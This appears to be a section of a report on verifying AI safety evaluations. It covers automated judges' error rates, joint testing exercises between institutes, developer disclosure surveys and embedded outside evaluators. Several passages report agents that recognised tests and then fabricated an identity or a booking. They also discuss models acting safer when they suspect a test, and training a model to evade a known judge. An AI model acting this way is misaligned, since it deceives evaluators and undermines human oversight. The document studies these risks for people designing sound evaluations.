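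Across ten measures, the judges' average scores had correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 with the human averages for retail conversations, compared with 0.30 and 0.59 for telecom. Singh and colleagues suggest that a simple linear correction for each measure would be reasonable in retail, though they didn't test one, and they doubt that rescaling would be enough in telecom. The retail correlations show only that measures with high human scores also tended to get high scores from the judges. Correcting a single measure would require the judge's scores to rise and fall with the human scores from one conversation to the next.

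### What extra judges add

If a regulator required several judges, readers could at least see when a result depended on the developer's choice of judge. But the rule would have to give all the judges the same definition of harm. Otherwise, large differences in their results might only mean that they were measuring different things, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's protocols partly were. With a shared definition, the differences would be more likely to come from the judges' mistakes, although a flaw in the definition would affect all of them.

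Combining the judges' verdicts can reduce some biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three judges, two of which had opposite biases about the order of answers. The panel was less easily swayed than most individual judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. In *CAREBench*, a panel with unequal weights agreed with human raters slightly better than an equally weighted one (kappa of 0.55 versus 0.50).

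Keeman and Keeman call weighting judges equally unsafe when one of them is an outlier. Gemini rated 9.7% of the responses to crises as failures, compared with 26.7% for GPT and 30.8% for Claude. In one conversation, a user had the means of self-harm at hand and the chatbot neither escalated nor offered resources. Gemini gave the response full marks, and the average of the three judges stayed above 3 out of 5.

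This is a good argument against publishing only an average, but their data don't show that averaging is worse in general. They compared the judges with a psychologist's ratings of 173 messages. The equally weighted average agreed with the psychologist better than any single judge on two of the six scales, and almost as well as the best judge on a third. It did clearly worse than the best judge on crisis handling, but that comparison used only about 11 messages. The psychologist also works for the lab that designed the test and offers its own judge as an alternative. Publishing each judge's failure rate next to the average would make an outlier like Gemini easy to spot.

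The labelled answers from Wan and colleagues show what a panel would have added in one case. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 39 of the 48 harmful answers were among the 112 on which they split. A rule that counted only unanimous flags would have caught at most nine harmful answers. A person who read every answer flagged by at least one evaluator would have found at least 45 of the 48 by reading 122 answers instead of all 1,040. But one of the classifiers, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 65 answers, including 45 of the harmful ones. The other seven evaluators would have added 57 answers to read and at most three more harmful ones. No one could have known that Llama Guard 3 was nearly sufficient without the human labels.

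## Comparisons in which several organisations test the same model

In joint exercises between 2024 and 2026, organisations that tested the same model got results up to 23 percentage points apart, and they identified causes for some of the differences. They also found mistakes that an organisation working alone might well have published. But far fewer organisations ran the same test independently than were listed as participants.

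### What an interlaboratory comparison measures

Chemists have a standard method for finding out how far laboratories can be trusted to agree. An organiser divides one sample, such as water containing lead, among many laboratories. Each laboratory measures its portion several times and reports the results without seeing anyone else's. The analysis treats every measurement as

result = true value + laboratory's bias + random error

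The spread of one laboratory's repeated measurements shows its random error. If the laboratories' averages differ by more than random error can explain, the excess shows how much their biases vary. An organiser who knows how much lead was added to the water can also calculate each laboratory's bias, which is the idea behind compulsory proficiency tests for clinical laboratories. An organiser who doesn't know the true value has to use the average of all the laboratories instead, and so can't detect an error that they all share.

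The method needs a fair number of laboratories to estimate precisely how much their results vary. With three, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between laboratories runs from about half the observed figure to more than six times it. With ten, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed figure.

In an AI version, perhaps ten organisations would each run the same safety test on the same model several times, without conferring. None of the exercises described here did this, though two came close in different ways.

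### The 2024 pilot

The first comparison was a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group of government institutes that wrote the official advice on automated judges described earlier. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (UK AISI, 2026). In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The network published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

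| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and in the limits they had set on output length. After debugging, Singapore's score was almost the same as the US score.

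This is a good argument for having a second organisation test the same model. A score of 89.9% doesn't look wrong in itself, and Singapore might have had no reason to check it. But the second score showed only that something was wrong, and the teams needed each other's logs to find the cause. Debugging after everyone has seen the results is also risky, because people look hardest for mistakes in the result that stands out. The network discussed registering experiments in advance, which would at least preserve the original figures.

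The reading scores differed for another reason. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and the American team spent extra time improving its own. Its score was 9.4 points higher because it measured what the model could do with careful prompting, rather than what it did with the basic instructions the British team used. Neither team had made a mistake. Similarly, in a safety test, an organisation that tries harder to get harmful answers will tend to report a higher unsafe rate.

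The standard deviation of the three reading scores is 4.7 points, but with so few institutes, its confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 30 points. Both tests also measured ability using questions with fixed right answers. A safety test would usually need a judge to score the responses, which adds another source of disagreement.

### Many participants, one set of runs

The network's next two exercises involved more institutes and did measure safety, but usually only one institute ran each test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, which tested the open models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests. The other institutes translated prompts and checked the judge's verdicts, and Japan and Australia each reran one language to see whether the computing set-up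 affected the results.

The most informative comparison was therefore between the automated judge and native speakers. They disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges made a similar mistake with apologies.

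The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Nine institutes took part (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore again ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, now with two judges. One judge disagreed with the human raters on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so a general correction for leniency would have moved the Mandarin results further from the human ratings.

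In a separate strand on hacking skills, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two sets of tasks and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on the success rate. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of task set had the largest effect. The statistical analysis included terms for the settings but none for the institute, so it can't show whether the three institutes would have got the same result with the same settings.

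By reading transcripts, the testers also found a mistake in the instructions for one task. The instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this alone made four of ten attempts fail. Any organisation that used the same tasks would have had the same mistake.

After the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on prompts and software for its hacking tests before they began. This saved time, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Sharing a set-up makes results easier to compare, but it also removes the kind of difference between set-ups that had exposed Singapore's low maths score.

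*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews every member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own instruments. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, yet the Kenyan staff who were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring. For evaluator diversity, an exercise like this counts as roughly one testing organisation with a good deal of human checking, however many institutes sign the report.

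### Two institutes with separate pipelines

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise published by the whole network, but in June 2026 its Singaporean and Korean institutes published a smaller one that was better suited to comparing testers. The two institutes tested three agents on 12 office and customer-service tasks (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one task, the agent had to send outside partners a summary of a meeting without revealing that its own company was thinking of suing them. The institutes agreed on the tasks, the judge and the scoring criteria, then each built its own software and ran every task ten times per agent.

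The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion on the six tasks Singapore had designed.

| Agent | Fully safe: Singapore's runs | Fully safe: Korea's runs | Fully safe and correct: Singapore's runs | Fully safe and correct: Korea's runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

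Baek and colleagues take the variation between the two sets of runs as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with separate pipelines. Model B's 23-point gap supports this reading, since chance would produce one that large only about 1% of the time. But it is the largest of six such gaps, counting the Korean tasks, and the other five are all under 5 points. It also comes almost entirely from task completion rather than safety, since Model B handled data safely in nearly every run at both institutes but completed the tasks correctly less often in Korea's runs.

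On safety alone, the two institutes' results differed by at most 7.5 points for any agent on either set of tasks, which is within the range expected by chance for 50 to 60 runs. Both found Model B the safest. This is more encouraging than the headline gap, but the institutes had agreed in advance on the judge and the criteria, and changing those had a large effect on results in the experiments on judges.

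Korea's pipeline connected its agents to some live services where Singapore's used imitations. The pipelines also differed in how they simulated the customer and how they limited the length of a run. Any of these differences could have caused the gap in correctness.

They also affected how much of the safety test an agent reached. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes marked criteria the agent didn't reach "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. For Model C on the Korean tasks, this applied to 2.5% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's. Without these percentages, a reader could mistake an agent that often fails early for a careful one.

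### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models. It warned that the comparisons weren't exact, because it had different access to Claude than to its own models, which it also knew much better.

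One test put 60 forbidden questions to each model, disguising each question in about 20 ways, and an automated judge scored the answers. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers marked as failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the judge's mistakes. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the judge marked as a success. Opus 4 instead listed lawful ways to screen tenants and the landlord's duties under the Fair Housing Act, which the judge marked as a failure.

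The judge made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude, perhaps because OpenAI had developed it mainly on the blunter refusals of its own models. Fiedler found that raw scores can put the wrong model ahead when a judge's error rates differ between the models being compared, as they did here. The larger gap between these reasoning models and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained after the manual review.

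In this case an outside organisation's score was misleading, and the reason came to light only because OpenAI chose to check a result that made its own models look good. A regulator could make such checks depend less on goodwill by giving the tested developer the transcripts before publication. The developer would presumably look only for mistakes that had lowered its score, so someone else would have to check the tasks marked as passed.

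The choice of prompts could also favour Claude. Another of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which human attackers had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses in the same way.

On OpenAI's disguised questions, o4-mini was among the strongest models, but it did less well in Anthropic's tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. The two findings are compatible, but they can't be treated as two measurements of the same quantity, because resisting a disguised question is different from refusing to help in a simulated scenario.

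The American and British AI safety institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. NIST describes their tests as "separate but complementary". Dividing the work this way covers more risks than repeating one test would, but it reveals less about either institute's errors.

### Obstacles to a proper comparison

Every organisation in a comparison needs to test the same version of the model. The network mostly used open models, which each institute can download and keep, but it warns in its pilot report that results may still vary with the model's version, its numerical precision and the hardware it runs on. Frontier developers mostly keep their models closed and update them often. OpenAI, for example, had already launched GPT-5 by the time it published its results. A regulator that wanted a real comparison would have to make the developer keep one version available, with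 the same safeguards and access for every tester, until all the testers had finished.

These exercises also lack a known correct answer, such as the known quantity of lead in a sample used to compare laboratories. In the language exercise, some prompts asked for help with copyright violations, and one involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. In the agent exercise, raters disagreed about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some raters forced doubtful cases into "pass" or "fail", while others marked them "not applicable".

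An organiser could avoid part of this problem by circulating stored answers instead of a model. Each organisation would score the same few hundred answers with its own judge and raters, and the organiser would compare the results with labels a separate panel had agreed on beforehand. This would test only the scoring, but much of the variation arises there, and nobody would have to freeze a model or run an agent.

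Repeating a full evaluation is expensive. The Singaporean and Korean institutes each built separate software and carried out 360 runs for their 12 tasks. The agent exercise of July 2025 required about 1,200 translated tasks, 1,000 translated tools and people to read the results in every language, which probably explains why the institutes divided the work instead of repeating it. In the hacking strand, Seah and colleagues found that ten attempts per task gave hardly less uncertainty than five, so a regulator might do better to pay for a second organisation than for more attempts by the first.

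### When a model recognises the test

Adding organisations doesn't correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently under test. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in ordinary use but only 2% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises three-quarters of the tests that any organisation runs. Every organisation will then measure about 4%. Ten of them would agree closely, and an interlaboratory comparison would show very little error. A panel of judges with correlated mistakes has a similar problem, except that here the shared error comes from the model under test.

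In recent exercises, agents showed a few signs of recognising that they were being tested. In the English part of the July 2025 tests, Seah and colleagues noted at least two cases for one model and five for the other, out of 156 tasks each. In one case, the agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, while remarking that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Baek and colleagues saw recognition in only one of their 12 tasks, a flight booking. When the booking site failed to open, one agent decided that it was in a test environment, made up a reservation and added the flights to the calendar.

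In these cases, recognising the test seems to have made the agents less careful, so the results may make them look worse than they would be in real use. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would be more worrying. The counts include only cases in which the agent wrote down its suspicion, so they are a minimum.

More realistic tests should make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this recognition to crude imitation tools and recommend copying the conventions of real software. The Singaporean and Korean institutes had already hidden local addresses and file paths and connected their agents to a working Slack workspace, which may be why they saw so little of it. If several organisations test the same model, it would be useful for their tests to differ in realism. A model that looks safer in the cruder tests than in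 the realistic ones may be reacting to the test, and this difference would not show up if all the tests were equally artificial.

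## Surveys of what developers and benchmark makers disclose

Several surveys have counted what AI developers and benchmark makers publish about their tests, but none counted how many publish their judges' error rates. The surveys show that most developers release too little for an outsider to repeat a safety test. The best-known safety benchmarks generally name their judge, but they are less consistent about giving its version.

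### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Because most answers were "no", they would often have agreed by chance, and correcting for that gives a kappa of roughly 0.75. Twelve of the 13 companies had published results on what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had evaluated their flagship model's risks before release and published the results alongside it. Only IBM had also published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation.

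None of the 100 questions covers which judge scored the answers or how often it was wrong. Released code and prompts would normally reveal the judge and its instructions, but a company can also name its judge without releasing code, so the Index can't show how many companies name theirs.

A survey like this can easily miss disclosures. For the six companies that hadn't submitted their own reports, the team searched public documents and had an AI agent search separately. On average, the agent found more on 13 questions per company and the people found more on eight. After the companies responded to their draft scores, the average rose by nearly 10 points to 41. Some of that rise may reflect new disclosures rather than ones the team had missed, but one person searching a few system cards would probably undercount what companies disclose.

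The average score had been 58 the year before. But 55 of the 100 questions were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, so harder questions may explain much of the fall.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If a model graded the answers, the report should identify that model and any changes made to it, describe the grading process, and state whether anyone compared the grader with humans or other automated graders. The checklist doesn't mention sensitivity or specificity, so a developer could perhaps meet the comparison requirement by reporting only that a comparison took place.

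*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Two analysts rated most of the tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing how the testers had prompted the model.

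Individual tests did worse than this best case. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. These totals combine the criteria on graders with all the others, so they don't show how many developers had checked a judge against people.

In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. The models had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI did state which format it had used, so an informed reader could have asked whether it mattered.

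Both surveys covered models from the first half of 2025, and system cards have been getting longer. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards, and the system cards average about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Even xAI, which scored 14 out of 100 on the Index, has since published an extensive card for Grok 4.6. But developers often run different tests, or the same test with different settings, so the extra length has not made their models much easier to compare. None of these surveys aimed to check compliance with California's SB 53.

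### What benchmark makers publish

Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks that measure what models can do. Nearly all had weaknesses in how their makers defined the concept being measured, turned it into a test or supported their claims. A judge's error rates wouldn't reveal most of these weaknesses, because a judge can apply a badly chosen definition of harm with perfect accuracy.

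*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of published results. It covers about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models, collected and standardised with software. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside parties had disclosed 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

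The basic settings cover how testers ran the model, such as the prompt template and the temperature, and don't include the judge. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* website does list the evaluator's identity among the details that published scores routinely lack, but gives no percentage. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, which may be partly because the software failed to find information that the benchmarks' makers had published.

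Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Organisations may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result, so the rate of disagreement across all tests could be lower.

Failure-First, which proposed the minimum standards for judges described earlier, has the only count that directly covers disclosure of a judge's identity and version. It covered six safety benchmarks, including its own, and does not say how it coded them.

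| Benchmark | Names the judge | Fixes the judge's version | States conflicts of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT | Yes | Partly | No |
| HarmBench | Yes | Yes | No |
| JailbreakBench | Yes | No | No |
| AILuminate | Yes | Partly | No |
| WildGuard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failure-First's own | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

At least one entry in the Failure-First survey looks wrong. It describes JailbreakBench's judge as "GPT-4-class", but Khan and Hadfield-Menell, who ran that benchmark, list the judge as Llama 3 70B. The survey also has no column for error rates, though at least one benchmark, JailbreakBench, has published them.

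### What a full disclosure would contain

Readers need the judge's error rates to correct a published score and the whole protocol to repeat the scoring. The list in Khan and Hadfield-Menell mostly covers the protocol. The "evaluator card" proposed by Failure-First, a short machine-readable file, focuses more on where the judge came from and whose interests it might serve.

| Item | Khan and Hadfield-Menell | Failure-First |
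| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and version | Yes, with its settings | Yes, with the date the version was fixed |
| Instructions and rubric | Yes, with policy text and examples | Optional description of the method |
| Scale and threshold | Yes | No |
| Error rates | Calibration evidence, with performance by harm category | Accuracy "if available", and agreement with other judges |
| Reference labels and who made them | Not listed separately | Only the labels used to train the judge |
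| Conflicts of interest | No | Yes |
| Updates | Repeated calibration on current models' answers | Policy on rescoring old results |
| Other protocols considered | Yes, with reasons for the choice | No |

A regulator would want both lists, plus a fuller account of the reference labels. That account should give the number of safe and unsafe examples, who or what labelled them, how often the labellers disagreed, and which models wrote the answers.

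Error rates for each kind of harm matter because an average can hide a serious gap. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually detailed figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups reported, so it missed images of Black children at least two and a half times as often. This classifier is a product, not a judge of a language model's answers, but a judge could have a similar gap. The HarmBench classifier, for example, missed much of Llama 3's misinformation.

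Disclosures should also cover the judge's training labels. According to Failure-First, one of StrongREJECT's judges is a small Gemma model trained on labels from GPT-4 Turbo. The small model might have learned GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward answers that begin with an apology, so anyone using the two as separate judges would want to know how the small one was trained.

A policy on updates should explain what happens to old scores when the judge changes. OpenAI advises against comparing GPT-6 Astra's scores with those in earlier cards, which is honest but leaves readers unable to tell whether the new model is safer than the last one. The developer could solve much of the problem by rescoring the previous model's stored answers with the new judge, which would need no new human labelling.

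The Failure-First card is presented as a calibration disclosure standard, but its file format has no field for a judge's accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. The written proposal does ask for accuracy on a validation set where available. The required fields cover the judge's name, type and maker, whether it was fine-tuned, whether its version is fixed, and conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore submit a valid card without any evidence that the judge works.

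Failure-First filled in a card for its own judge, a small DeepSeek model, and the result shows why an outsider should check such cards. The field for whether the judge's maker also makes models under test is marked "false", but the note below it lists DeepSeek as the maker of both the judge and one of the tested models. Software that read only the field would miss the conflict. Failure-First also discloses on the card that the project's documents had given the number of graded results as 17,311 when the database held 10,944. The mistake persisted because people and programs kept checking the figure against older documents instead of the database.

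Another entry reports that an earlier judge had scored 10,944 results before an audit put its accuracy at 15%. The audit covered 20 examples, so the judge was right on three, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. That is enough evidence to reject the judge, but far too little to correct its scores. The proposal recommends at least 50 human-labelled examples, and that minimum would still leave wide uncertainty.

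### Objections to publishing calibration data

#### Reference sets leak into training

Labelled answers that a benchmark maker publishes may end up in the training data of later judges. A judge that has memorised some of the labels will look more accurate than it is. Suppose it has seen 30% of the unsafe examples and gets all of those right, but catches only 80% of the unsafe answers it hasn't seen. Its measured sensitivity will be 86%. The prompts can leak in the same way, and a model that has trained on them may refuse those requests without being any safer in general. Outsiders have little chance of detecting this, since none of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

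This is a good reason to keep most of a reference set private, but not to withhold the error rates. A developer can publish the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of examples without releasing any answers. It can also show readers what the examples look like by publishing one question, which Reed and colleagues point out is much less risky than publishing the whole test.

#### Developers can train against a known judge

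A developer that knows which judge will score its model can adjust the model to score well with that judge. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge that raises no false alarms catches 80% of them. The reported rate is 8%. If the developer then trains the model to phrase harmful answers in ways the judge misses, the judge might catch only 40%, and the reported rate would fall to 4% even though 10% of answers were still harmful. Correcting that figure using the judge's original 80% catch rate would give 5%, half the true rate. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model to do well on particular capability benchmarks, and warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing.

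But developers usually choose and run their own judges, so they already know what they need to do this. Disclosure gives that information to everyone else. The objection is stronger for an outside verifier's judge, and the verifier could reasonably keep the judge's identity secret until scoring is finished, then publish it. New human labels on the latest model's answers would also reveal the fall from 80% to 40%, whether the developer caused it deliberately or not.

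#### Some of the material is dangerous

Labelled answers about biological weapons could help someone build one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that party. When Reed and colleagues scored the three reports, they accepted these statements in place of details withheld as sensitive. A developer can also remove only the most dangerous parts of an example, such as the name of a pathogen.

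OpenAI's image classifier is an extreme case, because possessing the test material is a crime in most places. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and still published results by estimated age, race and sex. A developer that can do that can probably publish error rates for a judge of text about explosives.

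Error rates can be sensitive when the classifier that scores a test also blocks dangerous answers in a product. In that case, the developer could publish an overall error rate and give the breakdown to the verifier. Withholding the breakdown would be harder to justify for a judge used only in testing.

#### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers may treat their rubrics and prompting methods as commercially valuable, and some of these probably are, but reporting a sensitivity of 80% reveals very little about how the developer achieved it. The Index also suggests that companies differ more in what they are willing to disclose than in what they could safely disclose. IBM scored 95 out of 100 and published figures for the cost of building its model, which most of its competitors withhold. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding other information, but both described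 how they protect their models from theft.

Fear of criticism may be a bigger obstacle. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that publishing evidence of risks could make lawsuits more likely, while evidence of capabilities helps to sell the model. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly report that makers of child-safety classifiers have been reluctant to be the first to publish. A company that publishes a poor error rate risks bad press, and nobody can tell whether competitors that publish nothing are doing worse. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove much of this disadvantage, though it would not protect a company from lawsuits over what the figures showed.

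#### Readers may ignore or misread the figures

Few people will look for a specificity figure in a 30,000-word document, and those who find it may misunderstand it. A reader could take the 61% figure as proof that OpenAI's classifier is worse than other companies' classifiers, even though those companies haven't published comparable figures. Someone who sees that a judge is "95% specific" may assume that 95% of the answers it flags are harmful. But if 3% of answers are harmful and the judge catches 80% of them, about two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms.

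The simplest remedy is to print the corrected rate and its interval next to the raw score, so readers don't have to calculate them. A standard file would also let journalists, auditors and researchers compare developers automatically. Reuel and colleagues present the same records differently for researchers and policy readers, and they interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy officials about which details they needed. Interviews can't show whether these presentations help readers draw better conclusions; that would need an experiment. A regulator applying a legal limit would need to read the error rates even if the public never did.

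Failure-First answers the complaint that disclosure adds paperwork by saying that its card takes about 20 lines and that benchmark makers already know the answers. They do know the judge's name and version. But a developer that has never compared its judge's verdicts with people's doesn't know the judge's error rates, and the labelling needed to measure them will be most of the effort.

### Summaries, confidential annexes and held-back tests

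Summary statistics are the easiest disclosure to require and avoid most of these problems. A public table listing the judge's version, its error rates by category, the number of reference examples and the source of the labels would not reveal dangerous answers or give future models anything to memorise. Readers would still have to trust the developer's arithmetic and its choice of examples.

A confidential annex would let a verifier check both. The developer would hand over the instructions, the rubric, the labelled answers and the judge's raw verdicts, and the verifier would relabel a sample. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes something similar for biological tests, where some information would go to the public, some only to trusted experts and some to nobody outside the company. The forum is an industry body, so its proposal reflects what its member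 companies think they should share. A regulator that adopted the idea should decide for itself which items must be public, since developers might otherwise move an embarrassing error rate into the annex along with the dangerous answers.

The verifier also needs to know that the annex describes the test the developer ran. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that a transcript is complete. Operating systems partly address this problem with hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file is altered. A developer could publish hashes of its reference labels and judge instructions with its safety score. The verifier could later use them to confirm that the annex contains the same files, and the files themselves could stay private. This wouldn't prove that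 the developer had included every run.

With a held-back test set, a third party keeps the labelled answers and uses them to test any judge a developer wants to rely on. The developer can't choose easy examples or train on the answers, and every judge is scored on the same test. But if the judge runs only on its maker's servers, the third party has to send the answers there, so it needs either an agreement that the company won't keep them or a copy of the judge to run itself. It should also limit how often a company can have a judge tested, since repeated scores reveal which kinds of answer the judge gets wrong.

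The held-back answers will also come mostly from older models, so someone still has to label a sample of each new model's answers. A reasonable rule would use the held-back set to decide which judges developers may use, and would require the fresh labels in a confidential annex for each major release. The public table could then give the judge's error rates on both sets of answers, and readers could take a large difference between them as a warning that it was judging the new model's answers poorly.

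## Case reports of outsiders checking developers' safety claims

Some developers have let outsiders see the kind of private evidence a confidential annex would hold. During 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others gave evaluators internal documents, unreleased models and eventually desks in their offices. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, did much of this work. It generally agreed with developers that the risk was low, but it once judged the supporting evidence inadequate and later thought a company might have passed one of its own warning thresholds. The developers had invited METR in and kept some control over what the public could read.

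### Tests shortly before release

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model just before its release. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported working with the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave testers early snapshots of o3 as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. It included their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decided how much of them the cards' readers saw.

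METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for o1, and it expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. Rushed tests of dangerous abilities tend to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is, because they leave less time for careful prompting. Such prompting raised the American institute's reading score in the 2024 pilot.

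OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test GPT-5 on hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long tasks carried out without help. It describes such work as open-ended, meaning that the outside teams use their own methods. Readers get a second evaluator's results for some capabilities, but these separate tests don't show whether OpenAI's judge mislabelled answers in OpenAI's own tests.

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees for income, and they can draw on classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that a company may lack. But in 2025 no law required OpenAI to give the American or British institute access, so they relied on its goodwill much as METR did.

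*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that tests of the final version come too late because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by prompting the model, and the model may recognise the test. Apollo's main example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose too early in development for a final test to catch. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

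### Working inside the company

In early 2026, METR ran a broader assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. The assessment window lasted four weeks.

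In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun working under these terms, and compared its members to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

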